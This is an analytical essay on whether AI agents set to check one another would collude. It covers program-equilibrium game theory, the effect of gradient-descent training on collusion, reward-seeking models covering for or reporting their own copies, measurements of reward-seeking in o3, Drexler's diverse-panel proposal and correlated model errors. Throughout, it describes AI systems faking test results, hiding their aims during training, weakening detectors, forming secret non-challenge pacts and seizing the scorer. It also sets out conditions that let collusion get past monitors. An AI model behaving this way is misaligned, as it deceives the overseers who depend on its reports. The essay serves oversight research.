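Game theory has an exact version of this situation, in which each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses the player's move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can do better by submitting a different one.

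The simplest cooperative example, which later papers call CliqueBot, dates from the 1980s. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. In the cookie game, a CliqueBot would look away for an exact copy and stop anyone else from stealing. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes, adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect. An overseer could therefore defeat CliqueBots by giving every agent slightly different code.

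A more flexible program would simulate the other one to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this by replacing simulation with proof. Its FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent. Two agents that each promise "I'll stop you if and only if you stop me" face the same ambiguity.

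Löb's theorem, a result from logic, implies that two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. The theorem says that if a formal system able to prove ordinary facts of arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If there is a proof of it, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

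If the logic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It can also cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, so small differences in code no longer protect the overseer. A version that checks only proofs up to some length also works if the limit is high enough.

FairBot cooperates even with programs that would cooperate with anyone, which is a weakness if the goal is to maximise points. Before cooperating, Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program defects against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

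Simulation can also work if the programs sometimes cooperate without simulating each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations always ends, after an average of 1/ε runs, or about twenty if ε is 5%. The last program in the chain cooperates, so every program before it does too. With more than two players, the number of simulations can grow without limit, because each run starts almost two new ones on average if there are three players, and almost nine in a market of ten agents.

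These results are about short programs. Agents that run on language models get most of their behaviour from weights, which nobody can read like source code, but they can write programs to act on their behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such programs. Given the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with revealing class names removed, the best model correctly judged whether a strategy would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent 88% of the time.

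Agents running on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other, and rewrote them after every ten-round game. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, while others were also told to cooperate or deceive. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies like tit-for-tat. Although they could read each other's code, repeated play gave them an easier way to cooperate. Since every game lasted ten rounds, the experiment reveals little about what these agents would do if they met only once.

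Christiano suggests that even if agents can't see each other, knowing how the other thinks may be enough for them to collude. Whether they do depends largely on what each agent maximises. An agent that picks the act with the best consequences will stop a theft, because its choice can't change what the other agent does at the same time. Another kind of agent follows whichever policy would be best to have, taking into account how others respond to agents with that policy. Two such agents may each let the other steal because each expects the other to reason as it does. Barasz and colleagues quote an old comparison with two good students who, given the same arithmetic problem, necessarily reach the same answer.

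Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is rational. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) credits work from the 1970s with the observation that a prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, an accurate predictor decides how much money to put in a box after predicting whether you will take only that box or a second one as well. The overseer needs to know which kind of reasoning the agents use, but doesn't need to settle the dispute.

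Christiano's last loophole remains even if the agents meet only once, choose single actions, hold correct beliefs, and can't commit, communicate or see each other's thoughts. They might still collude if they use a simplicity prior, which favours simpler explanations of what they observe, and one of them can simulate the other. He doesn't explain how, but perhaps a simulated agent behaves as the simulator would like because it can't tell whether it is in the real game. He doesn't know whether there are more loopholes.

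He worries that each repair only obstructs two agents that still want the cookies. He compares this to a system that wants to steal a cookie but can't jump high enough, which is safe only if someone has considered every other way to reach the cookie. On this view, a designer who combines one part optimised for X with another optimised for Y should expect a system that pursues some mixture of X and Y.

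### What gradient descent rewards

Christiano isn't convinced that this view applies to AI trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. The view assumes that agents will give up points now to influence what another agent does later, and he argues that this kind of training doesn't reward them for doing so.

In his simplified account, the system being trained receives an input and produces an output. The training program then calculates a loss, a number that is higher for worse outputs. It looks for a small change to the system that would have reduced the loss on that input, makes the change, and moves on to the next input.

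Suppose the system sees the other agent stealing a cookie and looks away. A slightly different system that was more likely to stop the theft would have scored better, so training moves the system in that direction. Looking away might have persuaded the other agent to return the favour tomorrow, but this doesn't affect training, because the comparison holds today's input fixed and includes only today's loss.

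Christiano supports this with a guarantee about regret, which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) defines as the difference between a learner's total loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. His post states the guarantee backwards, with the learner's loss "at least as large" as the alternative's. The correct version, for any fixed alternative and *T* rounds, is

learner's total loss ≤ alternative's total loss + *R*(*T*),

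where *R*(*T*) grows more slowly than *T*. According to *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010), gradient descent with suitable step sizes keeps regret to the order of √*T*. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

For example, suppose an agent decides only whether to stop thefts, and its partner steals every day for 10,000 days. The agent would earn 10,000 points by stopping every theft, and it earns one point fewer for each theft it ignores. If its regret can't exceed 2√*T*, where *T* is the number of days, the limit is 200 points, so it can ignore at most 200 thefts, or 2% of them. If it colluded throughout by ignoring every theft, its regret would be 10,000.

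This comparison gives the alternative an unrealistic advantage. If an agent always stopped thefts, its partner would soon stop stealing, but the guarantee scores the alternative on the thefts that really happened. Christiano acknowledges this, and his argument depends on it, because a learner that does well by this measure can't be giving up many points to influence its partner. Its discount factor is in effect zero, which is too low to sustain any of the arrangements above that depend on future rounds.

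But this holds only if each act is scored separately. If ten days of cookie theft form one episode with a single reward, training compares whole ten-day strategies, and the other agent changes from a fixed input into a partner that retaliates. An agent then scores better by looking away for most of the episode than by stopping the first theft, so training can reward collusion within the episode without violating the guarantee.

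Research on pricing algorithms partly supports Christiano's argument. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) covers families of learners that provably reach the competitive outcome, as his argument would suggest. It also notes that other natural algorithms have reached higher prices, some by learning tit-for-tat.

Christiano suggested examining temporal difference learning, which updates an agent's estimates of future reward, although he saw no obvious extra risk of collusion. That now looks too optimistic. Q-learning is one such method, and *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) describes 2020 work in which Q-learning agents that tracked enough history learned to keep prices high through rewards and punishments.

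Low regret on one side may not be enough either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a seller with no swap regret, a stronger guarantee which means it couldn't have gained much by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. If only the first seller in a market has this guarantee, many natural strategies for the second still lead to prices above the competitive level. Christiano allows for something like this, saying that other optimisers can influence a learner through its inputs, but he thinks the same is true of any software. The cookie game offers fewer opportunities for such influence, because a partner can't profit from stealing if the other agent stops every theft.

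He also lists design choices that might make collusion harder. Developers could split decisions into small pieces, so that each one effectively belongs to a separate agent with little ability to plan. They could choose decision theories that don't lead agents to cooperate through similar reasoning, give agents nearly opposed goals, and train against collusion wherever they can predict it. He credits Eric Drexler with raising most of these points. He would rather rely on the argument about gradient descent, though he accepts that that argument has limits.

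The guarantee assumes that the loss is convex, which roughly means that any path downhill leads to the lowest point. The loss of a neural network isn't convex. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, although he suspects that a very long training run on a flexible enough model could produce parts that distort the loss to preserve themselves.

He also limits his argument to agents trained on immediate objectives. He agrees that nobody should count on conflicting long-term goals to keep agents in check. The agents in his ten-agent market save points, spend them on computing power and plan for later rounds, so they resemble agents with long-term goals more than a system trained one act at a time. That may be why he takes collusion more seriously in that market.

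Christiano's last caveat is that gradient descent might produce a system that does its own planning and colludes, even if training doesn't reward collusion. He considered the possibility that, for many tasks, the easiest solution to find is a sophisticated agent whose decision theory allows collusion. He saw little reason to expect this, but thought that if it were true, developers probably couldn't control their systems' values either. They might end up with an AI that loves hamburgers and works in exchange for them, much as a reward-seeker works for points.

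## A reward-seeking model asked to check its own copies

Christiano's cookie thieves are clearly two agents, because each collects its own points. Agents are harder to count when they all run on the same model. A company may run thousands of copies of a model, called instances, and ask one to check another's work. The instances share weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they all have any motive that training built into the model. If that motive is self-interest, whether a checker reports another instance depends on what it counts as itself.

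Woodruff and Mallen (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, consider whether a model might see itself as the current episode, the running instance, every instance with the same weights, or everything that goes by the model's name. Pretraining text favours a broad view of the self, because people usually write about an AI by name, as if there were only one of it. Developers may reinforce this by training a consistent character. However, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the instance.

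The answer matters even without bargains or threats. In the earlier example of two agents checking each other's work, exposing a flaw earned the checker 2 points and took 5 from the agent that made it. Suppose the checker values each of the other agent's points as much as *w* of its own, where *w* is 0 for a stranger and 1 for itself. It gains by reporting only if 2 > 5*w*, which means *w* < 0.4. A checker will therefore report its copy's flaws if it regards the copy as a separate agent, but not if it counts the copy's points as its own.

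### What a model might be seeking

In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, broadens the idea of a reward-seeker to a fitness-seeker. A fitness-seeker wants whatever leads training or developers to keep its behaviour, or something closely tied to that. Mallen describes three idealised kinds and expects real models to be mixtures of them.

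A model might care only about the return on its current action. Return is the sum of the rewards from that action onwards, with later ones discounted:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *d* *r*ₜ₊₁ + *d*² *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *d* is the discount factor. Basic reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, strengthens each action in proportion to its return. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. If *d* is 1, every action in such an episode has the same return, and this model behaves exactly like one that wants a high reward on the episode.

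If the overseer scores steps separately, a model's behavior can depend on whether it seeks points for its current action or for all steps combined. Suppose a model fakes a test result in one step and can expose the fake in a later one. Exposing it lowers the earlier step's score by 4 points and raises the later step's by 1. A model that seeks only the return on its current action will expose the fake, even though it wrote the fake itself, and would also expose one written by another instance. A model that adds up the points for both steps would not expose it, because doing so lowers the total by 3 points.

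The classic reward-seeker wants reward on the current episode. Mallen points out that an episode need not match a transcript. If developers ask a model to confess to any cheating and reward the confession separately, the confession is a different episode from the cheating. If they give twenty instances one reward for a joint project, all twenty belong to the same episode. A reward-seeker therefore has a motive to report an instance that is scored separately and to cover for one that shares its reward. The overseer determines which motive the model has by choosing how to award the points, and may do so without thinking about collusion.

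Mallen's remaining kind of model, the deployment influence-seeker, tries to be the model used after training, even if that means getting less reward. Whether it will report another copy depends on what the developers do with reports. It loses little if they only stop the offending instance, but if they withdraw the whole model, the copy that reported is withdrawn too.

### Why a reward-seeker informs

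Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) that one reward-seeking instance would "happily rat out" another, because the checker would be rewarded for reporting and only the other instance would benefit from its silence. A schemer is much less reliable as a checker, because its copies may all share one long-term goal, which a report would set back.

As long as each meeting between the two instances is a separate episode, the checker has no retaliation to fear, however often they meet, just as in the cookie game played for a single day. If silence earns the checker nothing, even a slim chance of a reward makes reporting worthwhile. For example, if the overseer scores one check in a hundred and gives 2 points for a correct report, a correct report is worth 0.02 points on average. After training ends there may be no reward to collect, but Mallen thinks a reward-seeker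 may go on acting as if it were in training. A model that slacked off whenever it wrongly believed training was over would have scored worse.

Training could also narrow what a model counts as itself. A model that wants reward for all its copies might refuse to confess to cheating so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploited. It would then score badly on confessions. On a shared coding project with separately scored subtasks, it would lose points by helping other instances with theirs. Woodruff and Mallen therefore expect training in which episodes affect each other to favour models that care about only one episode. They think current training seems to have little of this interaction, but they expect more.

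The same pressure could instead teach a model to hide its wider aims. It would report its copies faithfully during training, so that training wouldn't change those aims, and cover for the copies later. Among reward-seekers in the near future, Woodruff and Mallen tentatively assign 55% to models that care only about the current episode, 25% to models that want reward beyond it and protect that motive in this way, and 20% to models that want it but don't protect the motive. On those figures, nearly half of reward-seekers would have some reason to cover for a copy. The 25% are especially difficult for an overseer, because they would pass any test they recognised as part of training.

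### Reasons to keep quiet

A reward-seeking model gains from informing on a copy only if the overseer rewards correct reports, which won't happen when the misconduct is too subtle for anyone to confirm. Suppose a confirmed report earns 2 points and an unconfirmed one loses 1, to discourage false alarms. If the overseer confirms a true report with probability *c*, the expected reward for reporting is 2*c* − (1 − *c*) points, which is positive only if *c* is more than a third. Below that, a reward-seeker stays silent even if it doesn't care about the copy it is checking. The overseer gets no warning, just as with collusion, although the checker isn't cooperating with anyone. Mallen suggests that developers might train checkers on misconduct that people can confirm and hope that they also report misconduct that people can't. But a model that is good at guessing what people can confirm may report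 only that.

Another agent might promise the checker a reward later. If that agent seems likely to end up in control of the scoring, Mallen thinks the promise would probably be credible, because the agent would give up almost nothing by keeping it. The agent might not even need to make the offer if the checker can work out that whoever ends up in control could reward its silence. But the checker may be too short-sighted to care about a reward that comes long after its task ends. Mallen considers it unclear how worried to be.

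When detection is unlikely, a checker also loses little by staying silent, so even a weak motive can decide whether it reports misconduct. In the example with one check in a hundred, the checker loses 0.02 points by keeping quiet, so a long-term aim that silence would advance needs to be worth only slightly more than that. Mallen thinks that a reward-seeker with a little long-term ambition could collude, particularly if it is confident that the misconduct is real and that developers won't notice. Short episodes don't rule out such aims. In *Two concepts of an episode*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a company that rewards a model promptly for actions that look good for long-term profit. If the company judges well enough, the model that earns the most reward may be one that wants long-term profit. A little decency, by contrast, might make a checker more honest when it thought nobody was scoring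 it.

A model's motives may also change after training. A model that wants reward may find that deployment offers none, and start to consider what it wants instead. Mallen worries that a single instance might settle on an ambitious goal and pass it to others through shared notes or code. Long-term goals are more likely to spread this way, because an agent with one gains by recruiting help, while an agent that wants a high score now gains little from persuading other instances to want the same. Continued training during deployment gives models a reward to seek, which should reduce this drift. But if the reward measures how well the whole deployment goes, a model may come to treat the deployment as one long episode and the other instances as allies.

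Finally, Mallen sees some chance that an influence-seeker asked to check another instance would stay silent because it expects that a report could get the whole model withdrawn. Developers might produce such models by accident. A pure episode-seeker is fairly easy to notice because, in theory, it would accept an honest offer of maximum reward in an isolated test, even knowing that developers would then withdraw it, while an influence-seeker would decline. If developers keep training until no model takes the offer, they may be replacing episode-seekers that report their copies with influence-seekers that have a reason to stay silent.

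### Getting repaid

Several of these routes rely on one episode helping another now and collecting its reward later. Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows why that is difficult. A traveller is stranded in the desert without cash. A driver, who is very good at reading faces, offers a lift in return for $100 on arrival in town. A purely selfish traveller will have no reason to pay once there. The driver sees this and leaves without the traveller, although both would have been better off if the traveller could be relied on to pay.

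Reward-seekers in different episodes that tried to take control of the scoring together would face the same problem. The one that finally controlled it could award points to anyone, and would gain nothing by rewarding those that had helped. The others can foresee this, so they have no reason to help. Mallen makes this argument about separate actions within an episode, where it is clearest, and says that in theory reinforcement learning favours agents that don't reward earlier help.

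But the hitchhiker has to pay $100, while an agent that controls the scoring gives up almost nothing to reward a helper. Suppose awarding a helper 100 points lowers the agent's own score by a thousandth of a point. It will make the award if it values each of the helper's points at more than one hundred-thousandth of one of its own. Slight concern for its copies would be enough, as would a habit of accepting deals that require little and help someone else a lot. The helper doesn't need to be confident of a reward, either. If staying silent loses it 2 points and might earn it 100, it breaks even at a 2% chance of being rewarded.

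Free-riding is the other obstacle. Suppose ten instances could each raise the chance of a successful takeover of the scoring by one percentage point, but each one that helped would lose 2 points on average from the risk of being caught. Success would give every instance 100 points, whether or not it had helped. If all ten help, each gains 10 points on average and loses 2. But an instance's own help adds only 1 point to its average gain, so it does better to let the others take the risk.

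The instances in control could fix this by rewarding only those that had helped. Helping alongside the other nine would then earn an instance 8 points on average, and holding back would earn it nothing. Mallen doubts that the instances in control could judge contributions accurately, so some temptation to hold back would remain. These obstacles don't reassure Mallen much, because a little goodwill or a rough record of who helped is enough to overcome each of them.

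### How far current models seek reward

All of this matters only if trained models care about reward, and high scores don't prove that they do. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a sceptical essay, counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A model that has only learned good working habits would not qualify, however many points it had earned.

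Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) forced a similar choice in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the scorer rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

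The test used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a stretch of training aimed at capability, before any safety training. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the scorer rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the scorer rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, gave a similar result.

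The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. This test used a harmless choice of coding style. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the scorer's preferred style was 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 in the one trained to exploit scoring. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the ordinary model and only 15 in the trained one.

These are the best direct measurements so far, though o3 is now an old model and the released version had further training. The growth over training was also less clear on two of the four main coding tests. More importantly for using a model as a checker, Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. A pure reward-seeker, which would inform on its copies, could get the same score as a careful schemer, which might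 not.

The hints about what o3 counts as itself conflict. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that o3 reasoned more and more about reward and oversight during the same training. In one test it wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation", which is how a model that cares only about the current episode would reason. In another test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. The rate of misaligned behaviour in that test was 1.7% at the end of capability training and 10.8% in the released model, and the consequences for deployment or for its capabilities seemed to be part of the reason. An agent that cared only about the current episode would not care whether it was deployed.

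Later models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal traces of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The Fable 5 result suggests that awareness of a grader affects what the model does, though such awareness is not the same as a desire to please the grader.

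Models seem less reward-seeking in ordinary use. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that a model that always sought reward would be less trustworthy in everyday work than the models people actually use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about oversight in only about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Both points fit the view of Højmark and colleagues that reward-seeking varies with context and is likely to be strongest on tasks that resemble training, which include checking another agent's code for a score.

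Woodruff and Mallen describe the case closest to the checker's position. Researchers deliberately built a model that exploited its scoring, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier to detect such exploits. The model worked out how to subtly weaken the instructions, even though nobody would apply the classifier to the episode in which it wrote them. Woodruff and Mallen call this weak evidence because the model was built to cheat. But other models have protected their peers in experiments without being rewarded for it, and some of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident gave up their own runs for the group, which an agent that cared only about its score in its own episode would have had no reason to do.

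## A large panel of dissimilar systems

An overseer who fears that copies of a model will cover for one another can use different models instead. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has developed this idea into a general reply to worries about collusion. He would put hard questions to many dissimilar AI systems. Some would propose answers and others would criticise those answers, and the overseer would not have to trust any single system. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 restatement of the proposal, Drexler recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

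Drexler has in mind systems that answer questions, possibly much better than any person could. For a large project, some of these systems would compete to write and criticise plans. People would choose between the plans, advised by other systems competing to point out problems. Specialised agents would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while others monitored them and reported to people.

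### What helps collusion and what disrupts it

Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder:

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents |
| Collusion works even if some agents stay out | Collusion fails unless every agent joins |
| Similar agents | Agents with different histories or opposed aims |
| Any agent can message any other | Messages pass only through limited channels |
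| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can't easily observe |
| All the agents know that these conditions hold | The agents lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Suppose that 20 agents on a panel want only points, and one of them proposes a flawed answer. If the overseer accepts the answer, the proposer gets 100 points and shares them equally among all 20, so each ends up with 5. If any agent exposes the flaw, the answer earns nothing, and each agent that exposed it gets 2 points.

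An agent that is sure the other 19 will stay silent does better by staying silent too. Adding agents can change that, because an equal share among 60 agents is only 1.67 points, less than the 2 points an agent would get for exposing the flaw.

An agent that isn't sure the others will stay silent has to weigh 2 certain points against a chance of 5. It stays silent only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all the others will too. Several of Drexler's conditions lower this estimate. Agents with different training are harder to predict. An agent can't exchange promises with others it can't reach, and if they decide only once, it can't threaten to retaliate later. If it doesn't know how the panel works, it may not know that silence would earn it anything.

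The estimate matters because a single report is enough for the overseer to reject the answer. One commenter on Drexler's proposal objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because plotters can more easily gather enough support for a coup in a larger one. Drexler answered that potential defectors make large human conspiracies harder too. Both can be right, because a coup can succeed without everyone's support, while hiding a flaw requires every agent to stay silent. If the overseer rejected an answer only when most of the panel reported a flaw, and each agent independently stayed silent with probability 0.9, the overseer would accept the flawed answer more than 99.99% of the time.

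An overseer can easily give opposed aims to agents that want only points by awarding critics points for defeating proposers, as Christiano does with team B.

Limiting messages matters because agents use private channels to make pacts of silence. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents playing a card game called Liar's Bar could choose to use a secret channel to a partner. Over 31 games they sent 1,869 messages, 73.7% of which contained a pact not to challenge the partner's plays. But OpenAI found in July 2026 that keeping agents apart is harder than it sounds.

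Drexler argues that most of the conditions that disrupt collusion are ones developers would want anyway. Competing proposers should give better answers, and varied critics should catch more mistakes. Developers can also run a fixed model afresh on each problem, so that it has no history with the other systems, and train it only on what it needs for its task. A commenter doubted that this would work for language models, which learn from a large share of everything people have written and which companies want to deploy on the open internet.

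### Some panels or all panels

Drexler argues against the view that several very capable systems would inevitably collude. One arrangement in which they wouldn't is enough to refute that view, so he doesn't accept examples of other panels that would collude as counterarguments.

Drexler's logic is sound, but it requires his opponents to prove more than he does. His conditions *tend* to disrupt collusion, but he has no proof or experiment showing that any combination of them prevents it. He also says that overseers can avoid collusion "readily", which implies that good arrangements are easy to build. Examples of panels that would collude are evidence against that claim. One commenter similarly said that people deciding what to work on need to know how likely an approach is to succeed. Drexler agreed that they have to weigh this, and added that his approach would complement work on making individual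 systems trustworthy.

### An outcome that every agent prefers

Yudkowsky objected that if 20 agents are much smarter than the overseer, and can all see that they would do better by cooperating, it is hubris for the overseer to expect to design a setup that makes them defect. The agents wouldn't need an ingenious trick to cooperate. Each could consider the range of agents that the others might be, estimate how far they would cooperate, and cooperate itself if the estimate was high enough (40% in the example above).

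Drexler asked for explicit assumptions and said that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. In his view, very capable systems would also infer that the others were unlike them and that some had adversarial roles, and would conclude that collusion was too risky. He rejected the idea of 20 minds with their own goals, arguing that language models learn to predict text and need not have goals.

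Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof on either side. He granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include a defector, but doubted that developers could reach such a set with current training methods. He found it easier to believe that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but asked what they could do to protect the world from the stronger ones that would soon follow. Drexler answered that they could design and plan defences, which people could build before the stronger systems arrived.

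Yudkowsky also thought it dangerous to build systems that check each other for deception, because they have to think about other minds and how minds can be deceived. He would rather have a single system that works on one narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. A critic working under that rule could perhaps look for faults in a chip design, but probably not for deliberate sabotage.

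His main argument requires an outcome that every agent prefers. Agents that want to control the world have such an outcome, because people are in the way of all of them. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, adds that once people have an aligned superintelligence, misaligned AIs will never get another chance at the universe's resources. They would therefore search hardest for ways to collude just before then. An agent that wants only points for its current task has no such stake in the future.

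If agents work only for points, the overseer can fix the panel's total points, as in the contest between team A and team B, so that no outcome is better for all of them. Even more intelligent agents couldn't find a deal that benefits everyone, because there wouldn't be one. But this works only while the agents can't change the total. If they took over the scorer, they could give themselves as many points as they liked, which all of them would prefer. The more capable the agents are, the less the overseer can count on keeping the scorer out of their reach.

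### Rivals, allies and copies

The commenters disagreed about whether agents that each want to control the world must be in conflict. One argued that two agents with different long-term plans for the universe are in a zero-sum conflict, so any alliance between them is temporary. Another pointed out that people might shut both down. If controlling the universe is worth 1 to each agent and losing it is worth 0, then removing the humans and tossing a coin for control has an expected value of 0.5 for each, which is better than being shut down. They would be indifferent only if each found its rival's victory as bad as its own victory was good.

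Team A and team B also share an interest in avoiding a tie. Yudkowsky thought that giving two AIs exactly opposite goals would take far more control over their goals than current methods allow. The scoring rule is enough to give opposite goals to agents that want only points, though real models may want other things as well.

The commenter who described the conflict as zero-sum also saw no reason for AIs to band together against people. One AI could just as well ally with people against another, and AIs that were partly aligned with human interests might form the stronger coalition. Yudkowsky replied that very capable agents could cooperate by modelling each other's reasoning, and that people couldn't join in because they couldn't model the agents' reasoning. An overseer can recruit a point-maximising agent without this ability, because the agent will side with whoever offers it more points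 and seems likely to deliver them. An overseer who controls the scorer is well placed to make such an offer and keep it.

Copies of one model are a harder case for Drexler. A commenter doubted that anyone knows how to make a model treat its copy as a different agent. Drexler answered that for some purposes an overseer should count all the copies as one source of information. The overseer could also deny them a shared clock so that they can't time joint actions. It could re-run a copy from a saved state to see what it does when circumstances change. If the copies are reward-seekers, scoring them separately may be enough, as Mallen argues.

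### What numbers and diversity buy

Suppose each of 20 agents breaks silence with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 44 independent agents, it is less than 1%. But if the agents all make the same decision, the probability is 90% regardless of their number, so the overseer gains nothing by using more than one.

Real panels probably lie between these extremes. As a simple model, suppose the agents all decide alike with probability *c* and otherwise decide independently. The correlation between any two agents' decisions is then *c*, and *n* agents all stay silent with probability

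0.9*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.9ⁿ.

If *c* is 0.4, a panel of 20 stays silent 43% of the time. Adding more agents can't bring this below 36%, because it doesn't help when they all decide alike.

A panel may fail to report a flaw because every agent missed it or because the agents that noticed it chose not to mention it. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes in much more detail than how often they would withhold the same information. Shared mistakes limit how much even an honest panel can catch, though they aren't collusion.

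### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choice. Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An overseer who picks the best model from each company therefore gets less variety than the company names suggest.

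Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent judges a panel is worth. The formula for *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. At this correlation, 20 judges would be worth 2.4, and a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. An answer counted as right if it matched what most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

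Numerical estimates can be even more alike. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), estimates from different small models correlated at 0.59, so 30 of them were equivalent to about 1.65 independent estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

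Even when the average correlation between members' errors is low, a whole panel can fail together more often than that correlation suggests. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that panels with identical error rates and identical correlations between pairs can still differ in how often every member fails at once. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while estimates based on the correlations between pairs gave only about 2%.

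On the other 95% of those problems, at least one model was right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern among 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This favours Drexler's plan, in which any one critic can overturn a bad answer, over counting votes. The overseer still has to recognise which critic is right, as in Christiano's market.

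Mixing model families helps less than one might expect. If two checkers each accept a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, they both accept it with probability

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*).

If each model is wrong 25% of the time (*p*), lowering the correlation between their errors (*r*) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared mistakes from 13% to about 11%. Halving *p* while leaving *r* at 0.36 would reduce them to 5.5%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one method of reading that activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time across families, against 9.8% within them.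 With another method, the rate was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

Measuring how dissimilar models are may be a better way to choose a panel than picking models from different families. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The improvement was small, at most 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

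### Shared choices

Agents that notice a flaw still have to guess what the others will do about it. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well people and 16 language models can do this without sending messages. They asked for answers to open questions, such as the name of any city, and counted how often two answers matched:

| | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
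|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two different models** | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |

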